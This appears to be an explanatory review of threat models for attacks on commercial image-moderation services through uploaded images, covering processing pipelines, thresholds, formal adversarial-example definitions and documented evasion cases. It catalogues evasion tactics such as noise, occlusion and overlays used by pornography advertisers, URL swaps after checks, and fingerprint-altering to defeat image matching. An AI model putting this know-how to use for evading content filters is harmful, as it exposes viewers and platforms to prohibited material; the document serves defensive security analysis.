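# Threat models for attacks on commercial image-recognition services through uploaded images

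## How an uploaded image becomes a decision

An image-recognition service is a deployed system that takes an image and returns labels, scores, a match or a decision. Some companies build one into their own platform, while others rent one through an API, an interface that lets their software send an image and receive a structured answer. Platforms use these services to filter posts, check identity documents, sort listings and assess insurance claims.

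Most commercial image-recognition services rely on a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that engineers have fitted to labelled examples. These networks make mistakes on their own, and people can also cause mistakes deliberately. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace the research back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues fooled simple spam filters by changing the e-mails. Work on neural networks began about a decade later, when Szegedy and colleagues found that barely noticeable changes to a picture can change the network's answer. An adversarial image is one that somebody has made or altered so that a recognition system gives the answer they want.

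A threat model describes who may attack a system, why, with what knowledge and means, at what cost, and what harm would follow. To write one for an image-recognition service, an analyst first has to know how the service processes an upload, because the neural network determines only part of the outcome.

### One photo, from upload to appeal

Suppose a seller uploads a photo of a framed still from a war film to an online marketplace. Such sites commonly use image recognition to screen listings. The AWS announcement *Amazon Rekognition adds support for six new content moderation categories* (2020) describes shopping and classified-advertising sites that want to find and delist hate symbols, adult products, tobacco and drugs.

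When a photo is uploaded, the marketplace's software checks its file type and size against limits that depend on the image-recognition service it uses. Amazon Rekognition accepts only JPEG and PNG files, up to 5 MB when the software sends the image itself, according to AWS's command reference *detect-moderation-labels*. OpenAI's moderation service accepts files up to 20 MB, according to its developer guide *Moderation*. Some services also accept a web address instead of a file. Whoever controls that address can replace the picture after the check, so that buyers never see the image the marketplace approved.

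Next, a decoder unpacks the compressed file into a grid of numbers, normally three per pixel, for red, green and blue. File formats can also store transparency, rotation instructions and sometimes several frames, and programs handle these differently. If the marketplace's decoder and the buyer's browser produce different pictures from the same file, the model does not score the picture the buyer sees.

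The software then resizes the picture and often compresses it again, to save storage and to fit the size the model expects, which removes detail. For an image of 1,600 by 900 pixels, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* recommend that the smallest face or object measure at least 45 pixels in either dimension. A small prohibited item in the corner of a crowded photo may therefore be too small for the model but still visible to a buyer who zooms in on the stored original. Resizing and compression can also make an attacker's changes to the pixels less effective.

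Before the model runs, the marketplace may compare the photo with known prohibited images. It computes a fingerprint, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture, and searches a list for close codes. Altering a prohibited image can change its code enough that the search misses it, and an innocent picture can have a code close to a listed one, either by chance or because someone altered it to match. New pictures won't be on any list. A platform that uses OpenAI's service has to catch known child sexual abuse material before calling the service, because OpenAI tells developers never to submit it.

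The model then produces a score for each category of content. Most research on adversarial images is about errors in these scores. The marketplace compares each score with a threshold and treats the category as present if the score is higher. Even a sensible score can lead to a bad decision if the threshold is badly set.

A business rule converts the result into an action such as publishing the listing, rejecting it or holding it for a person to review. Cloudinary, a company that manages images for websites, sells a ready-made rule on top of Rekognition. By default, it marks an image "rejected" if it scores above 0.5 in any category and "approved" otherwise, but customers can set other levels. OpenAI's guide instead advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and warns against using them to block images automatically. Exceptions to a rule can also create weaknesses.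 For instance, if the marketplace lets long-standing sellers skip the check, an attacker who gets hold of an old account doesn't need an image that fools the classifier.

Held listings go to a reviewer. Amazon offers a companion product for this, Augmented AI, and AWS explains that the customer can trigger reviews with a confidence threshold or a random sampling percentage. According to the FAQs, when a threshold is set, only predictions below it go to people, so a wrong prediction above the threshold passes straight to the business rule. With random sampling at 2 percent, reviewers would see about one such mistake in fifty. Reviewers also make mistakes of their own, and they make more when someone has filled their queue with false alarms.

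If the marketplace takes the listing down, the seller can appeal, and a second person may restore it. A persuasive seller may win back a prohibited listing, and an honest seller may lose the appeal. The larger weakness is that appeals cover only rejected listings, so the marketplace learns of a prohibited listing it missed only if a buyer complains. AWS observes that some companies take images down only when users complain.

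### What three services return

The marketplace can apply its thresholds and rules only to what the model returns, and the three best-documented commercial services return output in quite different forms. The table draws on the OpenAI guide, the AWS command reference, AWS's *ModerationLabel* (which defines the label format), and Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)*.

| | OpenAI omni-moderation | Amazon Rekognition | Google Cloud SafeSearch |
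|---|---|---|---|
| Categories for images | 6 of its 13 categories, covering sexual content, violence and self-harm | A tree of labels up to three levels deep | Adult, spoof, medical, violence, racy |
| Strength of the answer | A score from 0 to 1 for every category | A confidence from 0 to 100 for each label returned | One of five words, from VERY_UNLIKELY to VERY_LIKELY |
| Overall verdict | Yes, a field named "flagged" | No | No |
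| Left out of the reply | Nothing, though unsupported categories carry no information | Labels below a minimum confidence, 50 unless the customer changes it | The number behind the word |
| Sample in the documentation | Violence 0.86, graphic violence 0.38 | Weapon Violence 97.3, Violence 97.3 | Violence LIKELY, racy POSSIBLE, adult UNLIKELY |

A business rule can misinterpret these outputs in several ways. OpenAI's model checks only text, not images, for hate, harassment and illicit goods. The guide states that these categories score 0 when an image is sent without text, and a poorly written rule could treat that score as a clean result. In the guide's own sample, however, the unsupported categories have tiny scores rather than exact zeros. A more dependable check is a separate field that lists the kinds of input used for each score and is empty for these categories. Google's software libraries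 allow a sixth value, UNKNOWN, in addition to the five words, and a rule that rejects only LIKELY and VERY_LIKELY would let it pass.

The categories also differ in meaning between services. In AWS's sample, a file named gun.jpg gets the label Weapon Violence with 97 percent confidence. When Google introduced SafeSearch to developers, Robinson (2016) explained in *Filtering inappropriate content with the Cloud Vision API* that simple images of knives or guns would not count as violent, and SafeSearch returned UNLIKELY for her example. A marketplace that bans weapons could therefore buy a violence detector that works exactly as described and still publish photos of guns. The two samples are old and use different pictures, so they cannot show how today's versions would treat the same photo.

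According to Robinson, the model computes a score between 0 and 1 for each category, and the service converts each score to one of the five words. Neither a customer nor an attacker with an account can see a change in score that stays within one word's range.

Published accuracy figures are hard to find. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a performance figure for each of the 13 categories, all measured on text. For images, a marketplace would have to run its own test or rely on one by outsiders. For example, *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) compares all three services on the same 1,000 unaltered images from a pornography dataset. OpenAI's model flagged 912, Amazon's 962 and Google's 985.

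Those counts are not a sound basis for ranking the services, because only OpenAI returns a verdict. For the other two, Alecci and colleagues counted an image as unsafe if Rekognition returned any label or if SafeSearch rated a relevant category LIKELY or higher. A different rule would have given different totals. The 88 images that OpenAI passed are still informative, since an uploader needs no attack to get one of them past the model.

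### One score, two decisions

OpenAI's sample image is a single frame from a war film, so this example uses its scores for the seller's framed still, 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. A film memorabilia marketplace that rejects images with a violence score above 0.9 would publish the photo. A toy marketplace using the same model would get the same score but reject the photo if its threshold were 0.5.

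The same arithmetic shows how much an attacker has to achieve. To get the still onto the toy site, the seller must bring the violence score down by 0.36 without pushing another category over its own threshold. If the toy site had chosen 0.8, a drop of 0.06 would do. Now suppose that a rival wants the memorabilia site to reject the picture, which is an induced false alarm: making a service flag an image that should pass. The rival needs to add only a little over 0.04. Lowering a threshold makes evasion, which means getting an image that should be caught past the filter, harder, and it makes false alarms easier. (These are distances in score. The change in pixels that produces them varies from image to image.)

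Customers also choose which of Google's likelihood ratings to act on. Robinson describes one customer who removes only VERY_LIKELY images, to avoid false alarms, and another who flags and reviews everything rated POSSIBLE or higher. An image rated LIKELY therefore stays online with the first customer but goes to a reviewer with the second.

According to AWS, raising Rekognition's minimum confidence makes the content it detects more likely to be truly inappropriate but leaves more content untagged. AWS suggests trying several values on the customer's own images. The right value can also change over time. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration. A threat model that includes a threshold should therefore also include the model version and the date.

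### Adversarial images, formally

Write x for the photo as a list of pixel values, f for the function that turns a picture into an answer, and d for a change to the pixel values. An adversarial image x′ then satisfies

x′ = x + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ e, such that f(x′) ≠ f(x).

‖d‖ is the size of the change, and e is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attack may make. Serban and colleagues list three common measures of size. Suppose an attacker changes the values in a picture with three pixel values by 3, 0 and 4. The number of changed values is 2. The straight-line distance between the old and new picture is the square root of 3² + 0² + 4², which is 5. The largest single change is 4. A budget of 4 allows this attack if it limits the largest single change, but not if it limits the straight-line distance, so a budget is only meaningful when its measure is stated.

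Researchers do not all use the same third condition. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, require that the system misclassify x′, and note that some papers require only a different answer from the one for x. The two versions are equivalent when the system classified x correctly. When it did not, a change that corrects the answer would count as an attack under the looser version. For that reason, the attack success rate usually covers only images that the system classified correctly before the attack, and gives the share of them that get the attacker's desired answer afterwards.

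One can instead look for the smallest change that alters the answer, as Szegedy and colleagues did. A picture withstands every attack within the budget e exactly when that smallest change is larger than e. Carlini and colleagues point out that computing it exactly is usually impractical, so researchers approximate it by running attacks, which may fail only because they are weak.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, which *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes as f(x′) ≠ y, where y is the true label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label y* that the attacker chose, written f(x′) = y*. This is a stricter condition when there are many labels. If the service answers only "accept" or "reject", the two kinds of attack are the same, because the only wrong answer is the one the attacker wants. Evading a filter with many labels falls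 between the two. The seller does not care whether the model labels the war still "landscape" or "furniture", but would gain nothing if the label changed from "violence" to "graphic violence".

Threat models also differ in what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the model and all its parameters and can test changes on a private copy. Serban and colleagues count any preparation of the image as part of the system under attack, so white-box access to an upload service would include the resizing code. A black-box attacker can only send pictures and observe the replies. Black-box attackers differ in how many pictures they can send and whether they get scores or just a final answer. Outsiders start as black-box attackers with all three services. According to Alecci and colleagues, Amazon and Google disclose too little to characterise their models, and OpenAI has stated only that its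 model builds on GPT-4o. The marketplace's seller sees less than a direct customer would, perhaps only a notice that the listing broke the rules. But the seller can become a direct customer too, and OpenAI's moderation service is free.

In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) raise a long-running objection to the budget in this definition. They argue that most relevant attackers cannot make small, exact changes to a model's input, and that nobody can restrict them to small changes either. The first point does not apply to uploads, because users of cloud services can alter the pixels directly, as Evtimov and colleagues note, and a marketplace seller controls every byte of the file. The second point fully applies, because a seller may crop, tint or write over the picture as long as buyers still recognise the goods, and no budget on pixel changes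 describes that limit well.

Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change model is "highly limited", but defend it by arguing that a system that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. That seems right, but passing a small-change test is little evidence that a marketplace is safe from sellers with photo editors.

### The five parts of a threat model

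Academic threat models usually describe the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, as Carlini and colleagues do. A company deciding where to spend money also needs to know what an attack costs compared with what it earns, and how serious the result would be. Evtimov and colleagues take these two additions from ordinary computer security. The five parts might read as follows for the seller of the war still on a site that bans violent images.

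- Objective: the listing appears and stays up until somebody buys the frame.
- Knowledge: the site's published rules and the notice that follows each rejected upload, and perhaps the name of the company that supplies the model.
- Permitted changes: anything that leaves the picture attractive to a buyer.
- Cost: an evening's work and the risk of losing the account, against the profit on one frame.
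- Harm: slight. Some shoppers see a picture they would rather not have seen.

If the item for sale is an illegal weapon, the first three entries hardly change, but the harm is much larger, and so is the profit the seller weighs against the cost. Two threat models can therefore describe the same attack on the same model and justify very different spending on defence. Serban and colleagues add a caution that applies to every entry: the attacker in a threat model is hypothetical and may not match any real attacker.

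### Why a model error is not yet a successful attack

The formal definition asks whether f changes its answer, and most papers take f to be the model alone. The marketplace's decision, up to the point where people step in, comes from a chain. If p stands for decoding and resizing, m for the model and r for the thresholds and rules, the service computes

F(x) = r(m(p(x))).

An attacker who has found a change with m(x′) ≠ m(x) still has to get F(x′) ≠ F(x). The change has to survive p and move the scores far enough to cross a threshold in r, and every category that could trigger a rejection has to end up below its threshold. Even then, the listing may match a known image, be picked for random review or be reported by a shopper. Suppose the seller's altered photo lowers the violence score from 0.86 to 0.55. A researcher could fairly report this large error, but the toy site still rejects the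 listing.

Changing the decision may not benefit the attacker. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published cases that their reporters call "real-world", many of them from a catalogue kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. One reason it gives for discounting such cases is that the result would not satisfy an attacker with realistic goals. For example, a seller might blur the war still until the filter accepts it, but by then no buyer can tell what it shows. Another reason is that academics carried out the attack without malice, sometimes against real production systems, and it is unclear who else would want to.

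The extra stages do not always help the defender. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines Gmail's defences against malicious attachments, where attacks on the learned model that identifies each file's type can degrade or bypass the whole system. The same structure exists in any service where one model's output determines what the next one receives, though this case does not involve images.

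Evtimov and colleagues found both effects when they examined deployed systems with millions of users. Attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component thoroughly. But the weaknesses often lay in the program logic that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate did not remove them. These findings come from experience rather than measurement, so they don't show how common such faults are. The marketplace, for example, might use one model to crop each photo to the product and a second to check the crop for violence. If the first model crops the seller's photo to the wall behind the frame, the second correctly finds no violence, and the listing is published.

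## Who attacks, and what they want

The seller of the still image of war wants the filter to miss the violence in it. Other uploaders to the same marketplace want different mistakes, and a few can get what they want from correct answers. The table lists the main objectives and the error, if any, that each requires.

| Objective | Attacker | Gain | Victim | Error required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evading a content filter | Seller or advertiser of banned goods | Customers | Viewers and the platform | Every category that triggers rejection stays below its threshold |
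| Inducing a false alarm against someone else's image | Business rival, harasser | The image disappears | Whoever posted it, and the reviewers | One category rises above its threshold |
| Passing an identity or document check | Fraudster with stolen or invented details | An account or a loan | The impersonated person and the company | A false match, or a forgery that passes as genuine |
| Obtaining a favourable label for a listing, refund or claim | Seller, buyer, policyholder | A better price or a payment | Buyers, shops, insurers | One particular wrong label, such as "severe damage" |
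| Avoiding recognition | Private person, impersonator, photo thief | Nobody can link the picture to its source | Depends on the motive | A missed match |
| Learning the filter's rules or copying the model | Competitor, or somebody preparing another attack | A cheaper model, or better-aimed attacks | The provider | None |

The evidence for these threats comes in three grades. A case counts as observed in malicious use if someone other than a researcher tried the method on a real service. In a live test, researchers sent images to a working service, which shows that the service was vulnerable at the time but not that anyone wants to exploit it. In a laboratory result, researchers attacked a model on their own computers, usually without the resizing, rules and reviewers that surround a deployed one. The grades rank how well a threat is documented, not how often it succeeds, so a laboratory attack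 may work more reliably than an observed one.

### Advertisers on Chinese social media

Evading a filter is the best-documented objective. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, studied pornographic images that advertisers had posted on the Chinese discussion site Baidu Tieba and the Chinese microblogging service Sina Weibo, both of which prohibit pornography. They downloaded 4,042,698 images between March and August 2018. On Tieba, their crawler repeatedly checked the newest posts in the 63 busiest forums to collect images before moderators deleted them. On Weibo, it collected images from the comments under popular accounts, where advertisers find a large audience.

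To sort four million images, the team wrote software called Malèna, which relies on the fact that an advertiser must give customers a way to make contact and show enough sexual content to interest them. Malèna kept images that contained text or a QR code, located the people in them, and ran a classifier on each person separately to reduce the effect of noise elsewhere in the picture. It then sent the remaining images to four existing detectors (Google Cloud Vision, commercial services from Baidu and Clarifai, and a free model from Yahoo) and kept only those that at least one detector failed to flag. That left 4,353 images, roughly one in 930.

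The count is uncertain. In a test on 500 hand-labelled images, Malèna found 212 of the 250 advertisements but also flagged 21 of the 250 other pictures. At that rate, four million images would produce about 340,000 false alarms. Yuan and colleagues describe their finds as confirmed, so people may have removed the mistakes, or the test pictures may have been harder to classify than the usual post.

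The researchers sorted the advertisers' alterations into seven kinds.

| Alteration | What the advertiser did | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Scattered random specks over the picture | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Occlusion | Covered the most explicit areas, for instance with stickers | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotation | Turned the picture | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blur | Smoothed away edges | 829 | 19.0% |
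| Colour change | Removed or shifted the colours, including skin tones | 160 | 3.7% |
| Texture | Laid a pattern such as a brick wall over the picture | 132 | 3.0% |
| Transparency and overlay | Made the picture faint and placed it over another | 46 | 1.0% |

The shares overlap because advertisers combined methods, using at least three in 816 images. Anybody looking at the pictures can see these changes. All four detectors missed 35.6 percent of the collection, but the true evasion rate is lower because the researchers had already dropped every picture that all four caught.

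The team also looked for the kind of attack common in the research literature, a picture with almost invisible changes that still gets past every detector, and found none. To check that Malèna could recognise such pictures, they made 200 against Yahoo's model, and Malèna flagged 196. The negative result is fairly convincing for those two sites in 2018, but the search counted only pictures that fooled all four detectors. An advertiser on Baidu's forum would most obviously target Baidu's own detector, and a picture tuned against that one alone might not have fooled the other three, so the search could have missed it.

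Most of the images advertised sexual videos, comics and websites, or apps for live sex shows or sexual meetings. A few promoted gambling, drugs or virtual goods for games. Some images on Tieba advertised child sexual abuse material, which is much more harmful than the rest, although the images were altered in the same ways.

The largest campaign ran on Tieba from April to July 2018. The people behind it used 1,314 accounts to spread 1,325 images over 1,515 posts, with QR codes that led to at least seven mobile sex apps. All but 87 of the images were variants of one picture. Using many variants can help evade a list of known images, because adding one variant to the list may not block the next.

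By the end of August, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts the advertisers used, while 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active. The advertisers had taken over some of the accounts from ordinary users, who were therefore victims too. The paper's detailed analysis confirms 377 such accounts, although its introduction gives the number as 1,676.

Yuan and colleagues searched 80,000 images on Twitter and found only six of this type, a rate about fourteen times lower. They attribute the difference to China's stricter ban on pornography. If they are right, the amount of evasion a service should expect depends partly on how strictly it filters, so figures from one platform are a poor guide to another.

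### Phishers and the cheapest tactic that works

A phishing page imitates the login page of a bank or shop to steal passwords. Some detectors take a screenshot of a suspicious page and compare it with the pages and logos of well-known brands. The phisher uploads no file, but controls the pixels in that screenshot as fully as a marketplace seller controls a photo. Phishing is therefore a second example of how criminals deal with image recognition.

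Many academic attacks compute a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to move the model's score. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, asked whether criminals do this. In 2022 they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing samples, which experts had to check by hand.

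The vast majority of these pages differed from everything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the failures to "natural" changes that developers could not have predicted. They found deliberate tactics, all easy to carry out and decades old, in a small subset of the remaining pages. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, cite earlier work led by Apruzzese for two examples: changing the style of a company's name and stretching its logo. This evidence belongs in the observed grade, though most of the 9,000 pages may involve no attempt to fool the detector.

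Apruzzese and colleagues say attackers don't use gradients because a criminal will take the cheapest route that works. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argues that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, rather than optimising an adversarial example. The Tieba campaign, which used 1,238 versions of one picture, fits his description well.

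In a 2021 anti-phishing contest, teams had to get past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Contestants are not criminals, but the result suggests that a criminal in a hurry would rather make more attempts than take more time.

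Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's four-layer spam detector. Its upper layers, which need not use machine learning, stop most attacks before they reach the layer where deep learning is most useful. Some attackers never receive a reply they can use, and may not know that a model has examined what they sent.

A phishing page must deceive a person as well as get past the detector. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 people screenshots of pages that had got past part of a commercial detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some well-made pages deceived almost everyone, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised others as phishing.

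Ji and colleagues used a far larger set of 451,514 phishing pages imitating 270 brands, drawn from pages that companies had reported to an industry clearing house between July 2021 and July 2023. They retrained seven published detectors on the same brand material and ran six of them on the full set. On average, those six missed 38.6 percent of the pages that imitated brands they had been trained on. When the researchers added newer logos and screenshots to the reference lists, the average fell to 33.8 percent, so outdated lists accounted for some of the apparent evasion. Phishpedia's detection rate rose from 74 to 88 percent with the newer lists.

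Ji and colleagues examined 1,000 misses from each of the six detectors to find out why they failed. For the four detectors that rely on logos, visible differences accounted for 35 to 76 percent of the misses, pages with no logo for 4 to 9 percent, and pages with an outdated logo for 1 to 19 percent. The researchers call all of these evasion strategies. Some surely are, but a phisher who copied an old version of a bank's page would also display an outdated logo, without trying to evade a detector.

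In the remaining misses, the logos looked right to the reviewers. Many scored only slightly below the similarity needed for a match, and Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers may have designed them to fall short. This is weak evidence of intent, because a close copy that a detector misses will tend to score near the threshold whatever its maker intended. The pages were in malicious use, but the team observed the detector failures in the laboratory, using research models it had retrained itself, and there is no reason to think the phishers were trying to evade those models.

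### Hiding where a picture came from

An attacker who wants to avoid recognition needs a search or matching service to fail to link two pictures. A private person might alter a profile photo so that strangers cannot use it to find their other accounts. An impersonator who has stolen somebody's photo also wants to prevent a match, as does a website that uses a photographer's work without paying. All three may use the same technique, although only the impersonator and the website wrong anybody by using it.

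Image matching often relies on the fingerprints described earlier. A fingerprint is a string of bits, and a service can measure the distance between two fingerprints as the share of bits that differ. If two 64-bit fingerprints differ in 16 places, the distance is 16/64, or 0.25. The service would treat the pictures as a match if its upper limit were 0.3, but not if it were 0.2. The attacker tries to push the distance over the limit while keeping the picture looking the same to people.

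Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *It's Not What It Looks Like* on four public services that search the web for copies of a picture. They altered 50 face photos already on many websites, using a public fingerprint method on their own computers. An initial trial on five photos had left most of Google's matches in place, so they made the changes stronger for the main test. They then checked up to 50 results per search by hand, 2,578 in all. The table gives the share of photos with a true match among the first ten results, and the share of results that were wrong.

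| Search engine | True match in first ten, before | After | Wrong results, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinEye | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Google | 96% | 36% | 11% | 66% |
| Bing | 34% | 0% | 66% | 100% |
| Yandex | 86% | 58% | 21% | 90% |

Hao and colleagues report complete success against Bing, but Bing had found only 17 of the 50 unaltered photos, so the attack had few matches to prevent. Google found 48 of the photos before they were altered and 18 after. If those 18 were among the original 48, the attack succeeded on 30 of 48 photos, or about 63 percent. Yandex was the most robust at finding true matches, but returned them among a much larger number of irrelevant results.

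The researchers also tried the method on a political image. After the 2020 US presidential election, a tweet carried a cropped image of a Pennsylvania election worker and falsely claimed that she was filling in ballots fraudulently. The crop removed the observers watching her. A search with the cropped image returned 160 results on Google and 4 on TinEye, and both sets included a newspaper article explaining what had happened. The researchers then made two altered versions of the image. Google returned 11 results for the first and none for the second, and TinEye returned none for either.

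The false claim and the cropped picture were real, but only the researchers made the version that the search engines missed, so this case stays in the live-test grade. A marketplace that keeps its own list of prohibited images cannot apply the percentages directly, because its fingerprints and distance limit will differ, but it has reason to test its list against deliberately altered images.

### False alarms against other people's images

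A rival who wants the filter to reject somebody else's listing cannot edit the listing's photo. The rival has to get the victim to use a prepared picture, perhaps by supplying it as a free stock photo or a supplier's product shot, or take over the victim's account and upload the picture from there. Both take more work than reporting the honest listing, which may have the same result.

The studies of malicious use described above could not have found such a case, because they collected only images that detectors had missed or doubted. It is still worth taking seriously because in a targeted attack the attacker chooses the label, which could be a prohibited one. Targeted attacks have worked at least in the laboratory, and labsix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017) extended the methods for producing adversarial images to services that reveal scores for only a few likely labels,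 as Google Cloud Vision did. A rival has much more reason to try this on a marketplace that suspends accounts after a single rejection than on one where a seller loses only a day's trade over a rejected listing.

### Forged evidence and fooled models

Suppose a buyer asks for a refund and uploads a photo of a phone with a cracked screen. The photo may show somebody else's phone, or the buyer may have added the crack with an image generator. In both cases the model correctly labels the picture "cracked screen", as a person would, but the picture misrepresents the buyer's phone. The buyer could instead upload a photo of an intact phone with pixel changes that make the model wrongly label it "cracked screen".

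One practical test is to ask a careful person what the picture shows. If the person gives the same answer as the model, the fraud lies in the content, and a more robust classifier would not stop it. The shop would do better to search for earlier copies of the photo or ask the buyer to return the phone. If the person instead sees an intact screen, the weakness is in the model.

Attacks on identity checks also differ in whether they use adversarial images. A skilfully forged passport may deceive a human clerk as well as a machine. A stolen passport is genuine, so a model that reads it correctly has made no error, though the later comparison with the applicant's face should fail. An adversarial image would have to show a face that the model accepts as a match but that people can see is not the passport holder's.

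Fraudsters can also combine the two. Someone who forges a document could adjust the file until a forgery detector passes it. A policyholder who reuses a photo from an old accident could alter it so that the insurer's duplicate search misses the earlier claim. Hao and colleagues tested this attack on search engines.

Criminals used forgery long before image recognition existed. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), a study of industry practitioners, reports evidence of semi-automated fraud on machine-learning systems in the wild. That finding supports an observed grade for fraud against such systems in general, but not for attacks using images with calculated pixel changes. The 2022 search by Apruzzese and colleagues found no incident involving such images against any type of system, including identity checks. An insurer that counts the generated damage photos in its claims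 likewise learns how much forgery it faces, but the count doesn't measure attacks on its classifier.

### Learning the rules from correct answers

Someone who wants to know how a filter works can send it ordinary pictures and record the results. Yuan and colleagues made 20 altered versions of each of 250 pornographic images, sent them with the originals (5,250 pictures in all) to Google Cloud Vision and Yahoo's model, and compared the scores. They inferred that both detectors use colour, probably skin colour. The Google result comes from a live service, while the Yahoo result comes from a laboratory test of a model that anyone can download and run.

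The researchers learned this without either detector making a mistake. An advertiser could use the same knowledge to choose an alteration, and a competitor with enough recorded answers could train a model to imitate the service. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), which draws on earlier studies, practitioners worry most about model theft and tampering with training data, while most research on attacks concerns evasion. Practitioners' worries show which losses companies fear, but they aren't evidence of how often anyone attempts these attacks.

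### The attacks that leave no record

Suppose attackers send the marketplace 1,000 altered images in a month. The filter rejects 600, shoppers report 250, and nobody notices the other 150. The marketplace records 250 successful attacks, although 400 succeeded. If the attackers improve so that shoppers report only 100 and 300 go unnoticed, recorded successes fall by more than half, although 400 attacks still succeed.

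The phishing data probably leaves out the most capable attackers. The commercial detector that Draganovic and colleagues describe treats a page as phishing if it strongly resembles a known brand and as harmless if the resemblance is slight. Only pages in between go to human analysts, and the study drew its examples from that queue. The 9,000 pages that Apruzzese and colleagues reported also came from this uncertain middle range. A phisher who got the score low enough for a page to count as harmless would have appeared in neither collection.

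In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) studied messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. They could study only messages that employees had recognised and reported, so the most convincing ones are missing. Ji and colleagues also depended on reports, and 61 percent of the reported addresses no longer worked when their crawler tried them. Yuan and colleagues missed any picture that Malèna failed to detect or that moderators removed before the crawler arrived.

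Surveys of companies can uncover incidents that never became public, but only if someone inside the company noticed them. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) estimates how common such incidents are and concludes that they are less common than ordinary security incidents. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, citing an earlier source, asserts that attacks on machine-learning systems are much more frequent than many practitioners realise. Both claims can be true, and both cover more than attacks through images.

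Even when a company finds a suspicious image, it can rarely tell from the file how somebody made it. Fine noise could come from a gradient calculation, a photo app or a poor camera. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the claim in their own title. They write that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)", and call for forensic methods to tell the difference.

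## What attackers know, can change and can spend

Companies can rarely tell how someone made a suspicious image, so past incidents are a weak guide to what attackers can do. An analyst instead has to estimate this from what attackers know about the service, which images they can send, what they learn from each upload, and how much money and time and how many accounts they can use.

### Six things an attacker might know

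The terms white-box and black-box combine several kinds of knowledge that an attacker can have separately. The seller of the war still, for example, is very unlikely to have the model's parameters. But if the marketplace runs a model that anyone can download, such as the Yahoo detector in the Tieba study, an attacker who learns the model's name can get its parameters, unless the marketplace has retrained it.

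More often, an attacker learns only the vendor or model family from the name. This still helps, because the attacker can open an account with the same vendor and test images there. The attacker can also prepare images on a substitute model, a related model they hold and use in place of the hidden target, though these images do not always work on the target.

Outsiders seldom have the training data, but Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that similar pictures can be enough to attack an image classifier.

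The label set matters most to an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) noted that outsiders did not have a full list of the labels that Google's, Amazon's and Clarifai's services could return. For moderation, however, OpenAI and Google publish their categories. The seller of war stills needs to know only which categories lead to rejection, and can learn most of this from the marketplace's rules.

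Researchers often assume, without noticing, that the attacker knows how a service processes images. *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) found that several widely used attacks change the image after it has been shrunk to the model's input size. An outsider can only change the image before that step, and doesn't know the input size. One attack produced pixel values below 0 or above 255, which commercial services do not accept. Wu and colleagues tested three attacks on 1,000 images, against both a local model and a cloud service. Two did much worse against the cloud service, while the third succeeded only about 5 percent of the time against either.

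What an attacker knows about the defences can determine whether an attack is worth its cost. Some services compare new uploads with earlier ones to spot a series of near-identical images. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) observe in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that an attacker who hides such a series among ordinary images has to guess how many earlier uploads the service keeps for comparison. Guessing too low leads to detection, and guessing too high means paying for unnecessary uploads.

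### Which images the attacker can send

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe attackers by their action space, the set of inputs they may send, and distinguish five such spaces.

The narrowest limit on what an attacker can change is the indistinguishable perturbation, where the attacker receives a fixed picture and may make only changes that no person can detect. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to meet this limit and found no convincing case. Perhaps the closest case for uploads is a rival who takes over a seller's account and swaps a photo for a version that sets off the filter. The seller knows the original and might notice a difference, but a faintly visible change would usually be enough because few people inspect their old listings closely. Gilmer and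 colleagues acknowledge that invisibility can still help an attacker, since it makes an attack easier to deny and may let it run for longer.

With a content-preserving perturbation, the attacker still has to start from a particular picture, but may change anything as long as the content survives. Someone who posts an intimate picture to humiliate a former partner has to keep that person recognisable, but can add a strange border or a colour cast. Sometimes the audience wants the attacker to succeed. People watching a pirated boxing match, for example, will put up with odd cropping because they want to see the fight.

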